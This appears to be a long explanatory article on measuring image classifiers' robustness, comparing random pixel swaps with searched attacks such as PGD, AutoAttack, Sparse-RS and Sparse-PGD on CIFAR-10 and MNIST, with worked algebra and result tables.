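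Random swaps probably do more harm than deflection moves at the same percentage, since they treat objects and backgrounds alike and bring in values from anywhere in the image. Deflection did much more harm when the values came from farther away. With 100 moves, clean accuracy was 98.6% at a window setting of 5 but 94.4% at a setting of 100. Moving 100 pixels from farther away did about as much harm as moving 1,000 from nearby, where the old and new values are usually similar.

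### When detectability matters

If a picture has to pass a human inspector, scrambling 26% of its pixels gains an attacker little, because the inspector would notice. An attacker who only has to fool an unattended system may not care how the picture looks. A tester who makes a claim about covert attacks should therefore say who or what inspects the pictures, and measure how often the changes are detected at the swap fractions that cause errors.

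Whether people can see the damage matters much less for sensor faults, because nobody is trying to hide it. Detection can even help, because dead pixels stay in the same place across frames, so a program can find them by comparing frames and fill them in from their neighbours. Visibility also matters little when comparing two models on the same scrambled pictures, as long as people can still recognise the objects.

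If the finished system includes a filter or detector, the tester should run the whole pipeline. A 3 × 3 median filter would remove most of the speckle at an 11% swap fraction. The comparison between CNN-L2 and WRN would then depend largely on how well each network handles softened images, and the crossover could move or disappear.

Testing a classifier with a detector means counting correct labels, wrong labels and rejections. Suppose a classifier labels 630 of 1,000 scrambled pictures correctly, and its detector rejects 50 of those and 250 of the other 370. The system accepts 700 pictures and labels 580 of them correctly, or 83%. A second classifier without a detector labels 700 of the 1,000 correctly. It gives more correct labels than the first system, but also 300 wrong ones instead of 120. The first system may be better for a robot that can stop and take another picture, and the second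 for a photo archive where a missing label is as bad as a wrong one. The tester should also count rejections of clean pictures, since a detector that stops the robot on every twentieth clean picture may be impractical.

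## Comparing the result with an L-infinity white-box attack

Comparing a ranking from random pixel swapping with an L-infinity ranking requires a strong L-infinity attack, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In the 2018 comparison, the attack was adequate at the usual bound of 8/255, but at the large bounds where CNN-L2 overtook WRN, it took too few steps to use the full change allowed.

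### The steps of PGD

PGD repeats one small move. In brightness levels from 0 to 255, with a bound of `eps`, the version that Mądry and colleagues used to test WRN looks like this:

```
low  = x - eps, but never below 0
high = x + eps, but never above 255
z = a random point between low and high

repeat 20 times:
    g = gradient of the loss with respect to each feature of z
    z = z + 2 * sign(g)
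    z = z, with any value outside low and high moved back to the limit
```

A feature with a value of 100 and a bound of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive at every step, the feature moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then stops at 108 because another full step of 2 would exceed the bound. All 3,072 features move at once, and the program recalculates the gradient after each step because the best direction for one feature can change as the others move. The gradient-sign attack, usually called FGSM, takes a single step of size `eps` from the original picture.

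The number of steps affects the score. Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies for WRN at a bound of 8:

| Attack | WRN's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an undefended copy | 86.0% |

A tester who used only FGSM would overstate WRN's accuracy by about ten points. The last row shows that an attack has little effect when its gradients come from a network that is too different from the target.

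Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together. So they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

### Why a single PGD run can mislead

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated robustness scores to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of standard PGD.

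Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Its gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.95, so PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged but pushes the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found nearly the same problem in one published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant.

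Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, doesn't depend on the scale:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss equals −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive when the classifier predicts the wrong class.

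This matters for the 2018 comparison because weight decay shrinks the logits of CNN-L2, so cross-entropy PGD could be a stronger attack on CNN-L2 than on a more confident network such as WRN. The bias can't be large for WRN at 8/255, since better attacks lower its accuracy by only about two points more than PGD does.

Croce and Hein propose Auto-PGD to set the step size. It starts with steps of twice the bound and checks progress at set points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.

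AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the logit ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the nearest wrong label, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

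AutoAttack is meant as a minimal test, and some defences need more testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence with gradient masking, meaning that the gradient doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. A plot of the defence's loss around a picture was full of spikes, and much of the roughness disappeared when the evaluators switched off its random preprocessing. Such a plot takes little compute, and a spiky one is a reason to design an attack specifically for that defence.

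### The current standard at 8/255

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A version from late 2020 listed WRN with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under attack. An undefended WideResNet had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack.

The best score has risen a long way since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, with an average accuracy of 53.44% under attack. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 modified with MeanSparse, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. WRN is about 31 points behind that model, which makes it a historical baseline, and a swap test of it provides little evidence about the defences people would choose today.

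Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, made this model from an existing PGD-style defence that scored 73.71%. Without retraining it, they added an operation before each activation function that replaces values close to their average with the average itself. Small variations, including many caused by an attack, then disappear. The operation has a zero gradient inside that band, so part of the gain of 1.57 points could come from making gradients less useful to an attacker. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including Square Attack, and most of the 75.28% was there before the modification. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, which suggests a ranking from before the MeanSparse entry.)

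*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside attacks designed for particular models, especially where AutoAttack flags that a score may be too high. The aim is to stop new defences from being tailored to AutoAttack. These attacks still stay within the L-infinity bound.

A comparison with a sweep of swap fractions also needs more than one L-infinity bound. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several bounds on 1,024 pictures, which is a reasonable setup to follow for the L-infinity half of the test. The tester should use the same pictures and trained networks in both halves.

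### The 2018 L-infinity curves

Galloway and colleagues varied the bound from 0 to 128 out of 255, using PGD with 20 steps of size 2, cross-entropy and a random start. WRN was more accurate than CNN-L2 up to a bound of about 40, and CNN-L2 was more accurate beyond it. At small bounds, the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. WRN-Nat lost accuracy much faster than either.

They had expected WRN to do better on this test. They also found that 20 steps did little more damage to CNN-L2 than a single FGSM step, but noticeably more to WRN. They take this as a sign that CNN-L2 behaves more like a linear classifier near the test images.

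The crossover between CNN-L2 and WRN at an L-infinity bound of 40 matters less in practice than their crossover at 11% of features swapped, because both networks were much less accurate at 40. Below a bound of 16, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points to the small network's accuracy. At 16, CNN-L2 and the same network without weight decay crossed at about 15%. CNN-L2 and WRN must therefore have met at 40 with an accuracy of about 15% or less, close to the 10% of random guessing. In the swap test, CNN-L2 still had 63.1% accuracy with 26% of features swapped, so both networks were above 63% when they met at 11%.

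Such low accuracy is normal at large bounds. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small residual network trained with PGD had 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. No classifier can do well at 128/255, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by half the range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

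A more serious problem is that the attack is too short for large bounds. Twenty steps of size 2 can move a feature by at most 40 levels. That is enough at a bound of 8, where even a feature that starts at the wrong end of its range has only 16 levels to cross, but at a bound of 128 it may have 256 to cross.

If the start is uniformly random and every step pushes in the same harmful direction, the average harmful push for a bound $\varepsilon$ of at least 20 levels is $40 - 400/\varepsilon$. The rest of the change is scatter left over from the random start. This calculation ignores the limits at 0 and 255:

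| Bound | Average harmful push | Leftover random scatter (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 13 |
| 64 | 34 | 29 |
| 128 | 37 | 69 |

Beyond a bound of 40, the harmful part of the perturbation barely grows, while the random part grows quickly. By 128, the perturbation is mostly random noise. CNN-L2 overtook WRN just where the noise starts to dominate, and its large smooth filters probably help against noise. Its lead above 40 may therefore again reflect robustness to random changes, and may have little to do with worst-case L-infinity changes.

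Repeating the sweep with a step size that grows with the bound would settle this. A quarter of the bound is a sensible choice, since Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum and this step size did best on average among the fixed-step versions they compared. Twenty steps could then cover five times the bound. Until someone does this, the L-infinity crossover is weak evidence, but the problem does not affect WRN's lead at 8/255.

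### How far each test moves a picture

In both 2018 tests, WRN led when the perturbation was small and CNN-L2 led when it was large. This suggests that the size of the perturbation, and not only the norm, could explain the reversal. The usual comparison is between a swap fraction of 26% and an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which are far apart in size.

If an attack moves all 3,072 features by the full 8/255, the L2 distance from the original is:

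$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.74$$

Swapping 26% selects 799 features, each with an average squared change of $2\,\text{Var}(x)$. For a picture with a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives:

$$\sqrt{799 \times 2 \times 0.2^2} \approx 8.0$$

The swapped picture is more than four times as far from the original. Swapping only about 38 features, or 1.2%, would move it as far as the full L-infinity perturbation. The next table compares the two tests at equal L2 distances:

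| L2 distance | Features swapped | Ahead under swaps | Bound, if every feature moves fully | Ahead under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 1.2% | WRN | 8/255 | WRN |
| 5.2 | 11% | about equal | 24/255 | WRN |
| 8.0 | 26% | CNN-L2 | 37/255 | WRN, near the crossover |
| 8.7 | 31% | CNN-L2 | 40/255 | about equal |

The crossovers are at L2 distances of 5.2 and 8.7. The short attack didn't move every feature by the full bound, so its actual distance at a bound of 40 was probably nearer 7.1. A gap of this size could come from the assumed standard deviation alone, so the distances fit the size explanation fairly well.

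The pattern is less striking than it looks, because WRN has the higher clean accuracy and so must lead under any small enough perturbation. In any test where CNN-L2 leads at some perturbation size, WRN must therefore lead at smaller sizes close to zero, whatever the cause of the crossover.

The comparison also depends on the distance measure, and nothing in the 2018 data shows that L2 is the right one for these networks. L1 distance adds up the absolute changes. The full perturbation at 8/255 has an L1 distance of about 96, and swapping 11% of the features has one of about 76 if the image's values follow a bell curve. Measured by L1, the swaps at which the networks are level are smaller than the PGD perturbation at which WRN leads, so size no longer explains the reversal.

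### An experiment to separate size from norm

The two tests also differ in whether they search for harmful changes. A two-by-two design separates this from the pattern of the changes, and a sweep over L2 distance in each cell adds the size:

| | Random | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature changes a little | missing | PGD curves |
| Some features change a lot | swap curves | JSMA, at limits of 1–5% only |

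The missing cell is easy to fill. For each scrambled picture, the tester measures its L2 distance from the original, divides by $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, and moves every feature of the original up or down by that amount, choosing each direction with equal probability. When 26% of the pixels are swapped, the amount is about 0.144, or 37 levels. Some values would go below 0 or above 255, so the program has to clip them and slightly enlarge the other changes to restore the L2 distance.

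If CNN-L2 overtakes WRN at a distance of about 5.2 under both swaps and coin-toss noise, the size of the damage is enough to explain the swap result. If WRN stays ahead under coin-toss noise at both 5.2 and 8.0, it matters that swaps concentrate the damage in fewer features. Swaps also lower the picture's contrast, so the tester should run a third version that fades the picture by the same amount before adding the noise.

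The tester can also vary the size of the swaps while keeping the same positions. Let $x$ be the original and $y$ the scrambled picture, and give the networks

$$x + t\,(y - x)$$

for values of $t$ from 0 to 1. The number of altered features stays the same for every $t$ above 0, but the L2 distance shrinks in proportion to $t$. At a swap fraction of 26% and $t = 0.22$, it is about 1.74, as in the L-infinity test at 8/255. If WRN leads there and CNN-L2 leads at $t = 1$, the number of altered features can't be the reason for the change.

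The attacker's knowledge of the model is a less likely cause of the reversal than the size or pattern of the changes. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models with an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Models that did well under AutoAttack also resisted these attacks better. The success rate of one strong attack fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on a defence from 2020. The defended models therefore stayed ahead under the same bound even when the attacker couldn't see inside them. But these attacks still searched for effective changes, using either another model's gradients or the target's outputs, so the result doesn't cover random changes.

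### The linear case

A linear classifier shows how the norm can reverse a ranking even when size is held constant. It gives a picture $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, and the sign of the score is the label. Let $y$ be the true label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$.

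An L-infinity attacker again moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. With weights of different sizes, the cost to the margin is:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

An attacker who may change only $k$ features, each by at most 1, does best by choosing the largest weights. The cost is at most:

$$|w|_{(1)} + |w|_{(2)} + \dots + |w|_{(k)}$$

where $|w|_{(1)}$ is the largest weight in absolute value, $|w|_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. The actual cost is usually lower, because a feature with a value of 0.7 can rise by only 0.3.

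For random replacement, suppose that each feature has a probability $s$ of being selected, and that a selected feature changes by a random amount with mean zero and average square $v$. The margin then varies with a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{s\,v}\;\|w\|_2$$

Here $\|w\|_2$ is the length of the weight vector. Three different summaries of the same weights therefore govern the three tests. (Swaps also reduce the average margin by lowering the contrast, which this formula leaves out.)

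Suppose two classifiers both have a margin of 2 on the same picture. The first has four weights of size 1, the second has a hundred weights of size 0.2, and all their other weights are zero.

| | Four weights of 1 | One hundred weights of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\|w\|_1$ | 4 | 20 |
| $\|w\|_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| L-infinity change that uses up the margin | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unit changes that use up the margin | 2 | 10 |
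| Standard deviation of the margin, 26% altered, $v = 0.08$ | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The first classifier is five times as robust as the second to an L-infinity attack, but only a fifth as robust to an attacker who changes a few features completely. Random changes have the same spread for both. When 26% of the features are altered, a margin of 2 is about seven standard deviations, so random changes would almost never fool either classifier. A tester who ran only the random test could conclude that the two are equally robust and miss their different weaknesses.

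In the missing random test, every feature would move up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. By the same algebra, the margin would have a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is again 0.29 for $\varepsilon = 0.144$. For a linear classifier, random noise of a given L2 size spreads the margin equally whether it changes every feature slightly or a quarter of them strongly. The result of pixel swapping here depends on an L2 quantity, the same one that weight decay penalizes, although swapping is usually described as an L0 test.

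Deep networks follow this picture only loosely. The gradient plays the role of $w$ over a small enough region, but a full change to a pixel goes well outside that region. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient, partway through an attack, predicts the effect of completely changing one more pixel. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on an undefended model it was slightly negative. The effects of separate pixel changes were nearly additive, as they would be in a linear model, but the gradient poorly predicted the size of each effect.

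### Threes and sevens

Galloway and colleagues tested the linear case with classifiers that distinguish handwritten threes from sevens. They compared an undefended classifier, one trained on FGSM images with a bound of 0.25, and one trained with L2 weight decay. They attacked each one with FGSM and with the L0 test described earlier, which sets chosen pixels to white.

For a linear classifier, FGSM is the strongest L-infinity attack, so a stronger one can't have been missed by stopping the search too early. Training on the images it generates puts the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ inside the loss. For much of the training, this term acts like a direct penalty on $\|w\|_1$, and it leaves few nonzero weights. The trained classifier then resembles the one with four large weights.

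| Classifier | Clean errors | Errors under FGSM at 0.25 | Chosen pixels set to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.6% | 99% | robust |
| Trained on FGSM pictures | about 4% | about 29% | at chance after about 20 |
| L2 weight decay | about 4% | 59% | reasonably robust |

The defended and undefended classifiers rank in opposite order in the two tests, as expected from the algebra. The classifier with weight decay ranks between them under FGSM, and its accuracy declined gradually in both tests. The two error rates for the undefended classifier come from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

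Other results also fit the role of $\|w\|_1$. Galloway and colleagues trained two more classifiers with the same penalty setting, one penalizing $\|w\|_1$ and the other $\|w\|_2$. Both misclassified about 4% of clean images. Under FGSM, the first misclassified 43% and the second 64%. A much heavier penalty on $\|w\|_1$ reduced the FGSM error rate to 25%, lower than FGSM training achieved, but Galloway and colleagues doubted that this classifier would be robust in other ways.

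The size of the perturbation can't explain why the FGSM-trained classifier failed. Changing 20 pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of at most $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. FGSM at 0.25 moves an MNIST picture by an L2 distance of up to $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$, or about 5 if the program clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Yet the 20-pixel change reduced the classifier to chance, while FGSM left about 71% of its labels correct.

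However, the pixel test was not equally hard for all the classifiers. Galloway and colleagues chose the pixels using the weights of the FGSM-trained classifier and of one with a heavy penalty on $\|w\|_1$, so the attack on the undefended classifier targeted other classifiers' weaknesses. Its good result shows that it didn't share those weaknesses, but it may have had others. They call the test black-box, though they acknowledge using expert knowledge to design it.

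A fair version can be computed exactly for a linear classifier. Suppose the picture is a three and positive weights favour "three". If a pixel with value $x_i$ has a positive weight, setting it to black lowers the margin by $w_i x_i$. If its weight is negative, setting it to white lowers the margin by $|w_i|(1 - x_i)$. Sorting the 784 pixels by this amount and changing the top $k$ gives the most harmful $k$-pixel attack for that picture and classifier. Running this attack separately on each classifier would show how much of the undefended classifier's apparent robustness came from changing the wrong pixels.

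## Checking the result against attacks that search for harmful pixels

For a linear classifier, a tester can find the worst possible $k$-pixel attack by ranking the pixels by how much each can lower the margin and changing the top $k$. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the others, so the tester has to search for the worst case.

### Why surviving random changes proves little

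Take a fixed set of allowed changes, such as every way of altering 24 pixels, and let $q_i$ be the share of those changes that make the model mislabel picture $i$. Then:

$$\text{random accuracy} = \text{mean}(1-q_i)$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \text{share of pictures with } q_i = 0$$

Apart from sampling error, random accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. An image that the classifier gets right under every allowed change adds 1 to both totals. If one in a thousand allowed changes causes a misclassification, the image adds 0.999 to the random total and nothing to the worst-case total.

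Random and worst-case accuracy can also rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A fails on one change in a million for every picture, so its random accuracy is 99.9999% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Model B gets 70% of the pictures right under every change and the rest wrong under every change, so both its accuracies are 70%. Model A then leads by about 30 points in random accuracy but trails by 70 in the worst case.

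Repeating the random test tightens the bound a little if a picture counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly on every draw. If one change in a thousand is harmful, a single draw has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and 1,000 draws have a 63% chance. But there are about $10^{70}$ ways to pick 24 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels and set each channel to 0 or 1. If harmful changes are as rare as the one-in-a-billion failure mentioned earlier, 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss them.

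The bound also applies to L0 attackers, who can set features to any value, not just values already in the picture. Their options include every swap that alters the same number of features, so CNN-L2's 63.1% and WRN's 31.7% at a swap fraction of 26% are upper limits on the models' accuracy against such an attacker. Either model could be more accurate under that attack, or both could have zero accuracy.

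### Random noise and a search on the same MNIST classifiers

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran random noise and a searched attack on the same six classifiers. One was the L-infinity defence that Mądry and colleagues trained for MNIST. The others were:

- an ordinary convolutional network
- a rounding network, with the same architecture but with every pixel first rounded to black or white
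- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture
- ABS, Schott and colleagues' own model, which has a separate picture generator for each digit and chooses the digit whose generator best explains the input
- Binary ABS, which also rounds the pixels

The random test was salt-and-pepper noise. The search, called the Pointwise attack, first adds the same kind of noise until the classifier gives a wrong label. It then restores the altered pixels to their original values one at a time. If the label is still wrong, the pixel stays restored; otherwise the attack puts the noise back. The attack repeats these passes until it can't restore any more pixels. It needs only the classifier's label. Schott and colleagues ran it ten times per picture.

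The medians below give the number of changed pixels, out of 784, at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Classifier | Noise, median | Noise, accuracy at 12 pixels | Pointwise, median | Pointwise, accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 91% | 9 | 19% |
| Rounding network | 44 | 88% | 11 | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 88% | 10 | 34% |
| L-infinity defence | 13.5 | 56% | 4 | 0% |
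| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 96% | 36.5 | 82% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 95% | 22 | 78% |

The L-infinity defence is last in every column. But with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it kept 88% accuracy against all the attacks combined, while the ordinary network fell to 0%. The defence's thresholding first layer may explain both results, because a threshold can block a change of 0.3 but not a pixel that flips from black to white.

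The order of the other classifiers changes. At 12 pixels, the ordinary network ranks third under noise but fifth under the Pointwise attack, behind the two classifiers it narrowly beat under noise. Of the 15 pairs of classifiers, 12 keep their order, two reverse, and one is tied under noise.

Ranked by the median number of pixels needed to fool it, the nearest-neighbour classifier drops from second place to fourth. Its median falls by a factor of 16, compared with about 3 to 8 for the others. This fits how the classifier works, because random specks move a picture away from all the training pictures by roughly the same amount, so the nearest one usually stays nearest. A search can keep only the specks that bring the picture closer to a different digit.

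The test behind the noise figures was not purely random. The noise attack in *Foolbox*, the toolbox that Schott and colleagues used, searches for the smallest amount of noise that causes an error, so it has several chances to find a harmful draw. If each of 20 independent draws had a 5% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. A test with one draw per picture would probably have given higher accuracies, and so a wider gap between random and searched changes than in the table.

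### Sparse-RS: a random test that keeps what works

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, describe a black-box attack whose first try is a single draw of a random replacement test. It picks $k$ pixels at random and sets each colour channel of those pixels to 0 or 1 by coin toss. Everything after that is search:

```
M = k pixels drawn at random
z = x with each pixel in M set to a random extreme colour
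best = margin of z

repeat until best < 0 or the query limit is reached:
    A = a few pixels from M
    B = equally many pixels from outside M
    new = z with A restored from x
            and B set to random extreme colours
    if margin of new < best:
        z = new
        M = M without A, plus B
        best = margin of new
```

The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If the network gives the true class, "frog", 8 and the runner-up, "bird", 5, the margin is 3. A change that raises "bird" to 6 lowers the margin to 2, so the attack keeps it even though the predicted label is still correct. A random sweep records only the predicted label and starts again from the clean picture at each draw, so it cannot build on such changes.

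Sparse-RS keeps the number of altered pixels at $k$ throughout. It can restore altered pixels that turn out to be of little use, whereas Pixle, which copies pixels within a picture, only builds on its earlier changes. Sparse-RS also exchanges fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With $k = 24$ and a limit of 10,000 queries, it starts with four, then drops to two after 50 queries and one after 200.

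Croce and colleagues calculate how much this helps in a simple case, a linear classifier with $d$ features that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the attack exchanges one feature per query and starts with none of the $m$ most harmful features. The expected number of queries until all $k$ of its features are among those $m$ is:

$$(d-k)\,k\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}$$

Each term is the expected number of queries until the next useful exchange. When $i$ of the chosen features are already in the harmful group, a useful exchange replaces one of the other $k-i$ with one of the $m-i$ harmful features not yet chosen. When the attack chooses 24 of 3,072 features, the formula gives about 980 queries for all 24 to be among the 300 most harmful. A single random draw of 24 features would achieve this with probability about $2 \times 10^{-25}$.

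### What Sparse-RS found

On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues let the attack change 50 of each picture's 50,176 pixels, or about 0.1%. Two standard networks, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, then had error rates of 98.2% and 95.8%. These rates include the roughly one quarter of pictures that the networks got wrong before the attack. On the pictures they had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 97.6% and 94.6% of the time, with medians of 88 and 150 queries. When it was allowed to change 150 pixels, it succeeded on all of these pictures.

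Random changes of a similar size have very little effect. In the pixel deflection experiments, a ResNet-50 kept 98.1% of its correct labels after 100 random pixel moves. The attack that searched for harmful pixels left only 5.4% correct with half as many pixels, though the random moves were gentler and the images somewhat larger.

Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in this comparison, even though those attacks could use the networks' gradients. The strongest white-box attack with the same 50-pixel limit, a version of PGD for L0, reached error rates of 87.0% and 81.2%. Gradients poorly predict the effect of changing a whole pixel, as the weak correlations reported earlier show, so trying a change can work better than using gradients to predict its effect.

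On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks with a limit of 24 pixels and then 24 features. The table gives error rates, so lower is better for the network:

| Limit | L2-trained network | L1-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 24 features | 63.4% | 38.3% |
| 24 pixels | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Changing 24 pixels can alter up to 72 features, so the pixel limit allows every change that the feature limit does and many more. The L1-trained network's lead is 25 points with one unit and less than 5 with the other. Its error rate more than doubles when the limit switches from features to pixels.

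Sparse-RS also raised the error rates of ABS and Binary ABS, to 55% and 51% with 12 pixels and five restarts on 100 test pictures. Croce and colleagues quote error rates of 31% and 23% for the Pointwise attack, while the table above implies 22% and 18%, perhaps because they used a different version of the results. On either set of figures, the stronger search removed much of the apparent robustness. At 12 pixels, ABS had 95% accuracy under random noise, 78% under the Pointwise attack and 45% under Sparse-RS.

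### Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapt PGD to a limit on the number of changed pixels. They write the perturbation as a product:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The array $p$ contains a proposed change for every feature, and the mask $m$ is 1 for each pixel the attack may change and 0 for every other pixel. With a limit of 20 pixels, $m$ has at most 20 ones.

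The attack updates $p$ by following the sign of the gradient, as in L-infinity PGD, and limits the changes only by the valid range of pixel values. It can't take small steps in $m$, because each mask entry is either 0 or 1. So it keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores with the gradient, and sets the mask to 1 for the pixels with the highest scores. If four pixels have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1, and the limit is two pixels, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). If an update then raises the third score to 1.6, the mask becomes (1, 0, 1, 0).

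Many updates change the scores without changing their order, so the mask can get stuck. If it stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack still hasn't succeeded, the program draws new random scores.

One version of the update for $p$ changes only the values of pixels currently in the mask. The other also adjusts pixels outside the mask, so that their values are already more harmful if the mask later includes them. Zhong and Liu found that each version succeeds on some pictures where the other fails. Their Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations, and counts a picture as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

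The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks can change at most 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. The Sparse-PGD column shows the result for whichever version of the attack lowered accuracy more.

| Training | Clean | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity, ResNet-18 (PORT) | 84.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| L-infinity, WideResNet-28 (DM) | 92.4% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
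| L2, WideResNet-28 (FDA) | 91.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| L1 (L1-APGD) | 80.7% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| L0, older attack (PGD0-T) | 90.0% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| L0, Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| L0, Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

All four L-infinity defences that Zhong and Liu tested scored between 5.3% and 6.7% under Sparse-AutoAttack. These scores are slightly better than the undefended network's, whereas on MNIST the L-infinity defence did worse than the undefended network. L1 training helped more, probably because an L1 limit favours changes concentrated in relatively few features.

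Training on L0 attacks helped most, but only when the training attack was strong. The PGD0-T network kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD0, the attack used in its training, but only 4.5% against Sparse-AutoAttack. Testing with PGD0 alone would have ranked it among the most robust networks in the table.

The last two rows show gradient masking. Testing the sAT network only with Sparse-PGD would give an accuracy of 75.3%, more than twice its accuracy under Sparse-RS. Testing the L1-trained network only with Sparse-RS would overstate its accuracy by about eight points. An L0 evaluation therefore needs at least one attack that uses gradients and one that doesn't.

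The sTRADES network's 61.7% accuracy applies only to attacks on scattered pixels. When Zhong and Liu let the attacker change a single 5 × 5 patch, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, while a similar network trained on such patches had 55.9% accuracy. Galloway and colleagues' worry about fitting a network to one kind of perturbation therefore applies to L0 training too.

### What a search would do to the 2018 ranking

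The 2018 result suggests that WRN should do no better than CNN-L2 under any L0 attack over a similar range of perturbation sizes. The tables above don't test this prediction, because none includes CNN-L2 or the CIFAR-10 version of WRN, but they help identify which perturbation sizes would make a test informative.

At the 11% crossover, both networks were still above 63% accuracy, although random swaps had touched about 302 pixels if the fraction counts selected features. Zhong and Liu's L-infinity defences fell below 7% accuracy when a search chose just 20 pixels to change. With 302 pixels chosen that way, an L-infinity-trained network such as WRN would almost certainly be near 0%, and CNN-L2, which probably also had PGD training, would have to be exceptional to do much better. The prediction may well be true at those sizes, but only because both networks would have almost no accuracy left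 to compare.

The useful range is therefore about 1 to 20 pixels. The random-swap results don't support the prediction in this range, because WRN started with higher clean accuracy and was ahead at small swap fractions. To make up the difference under an attack that searches for harmful pixels, CNN-L2 would have to lose accuracy more slowly than WRN from the first few pixels.

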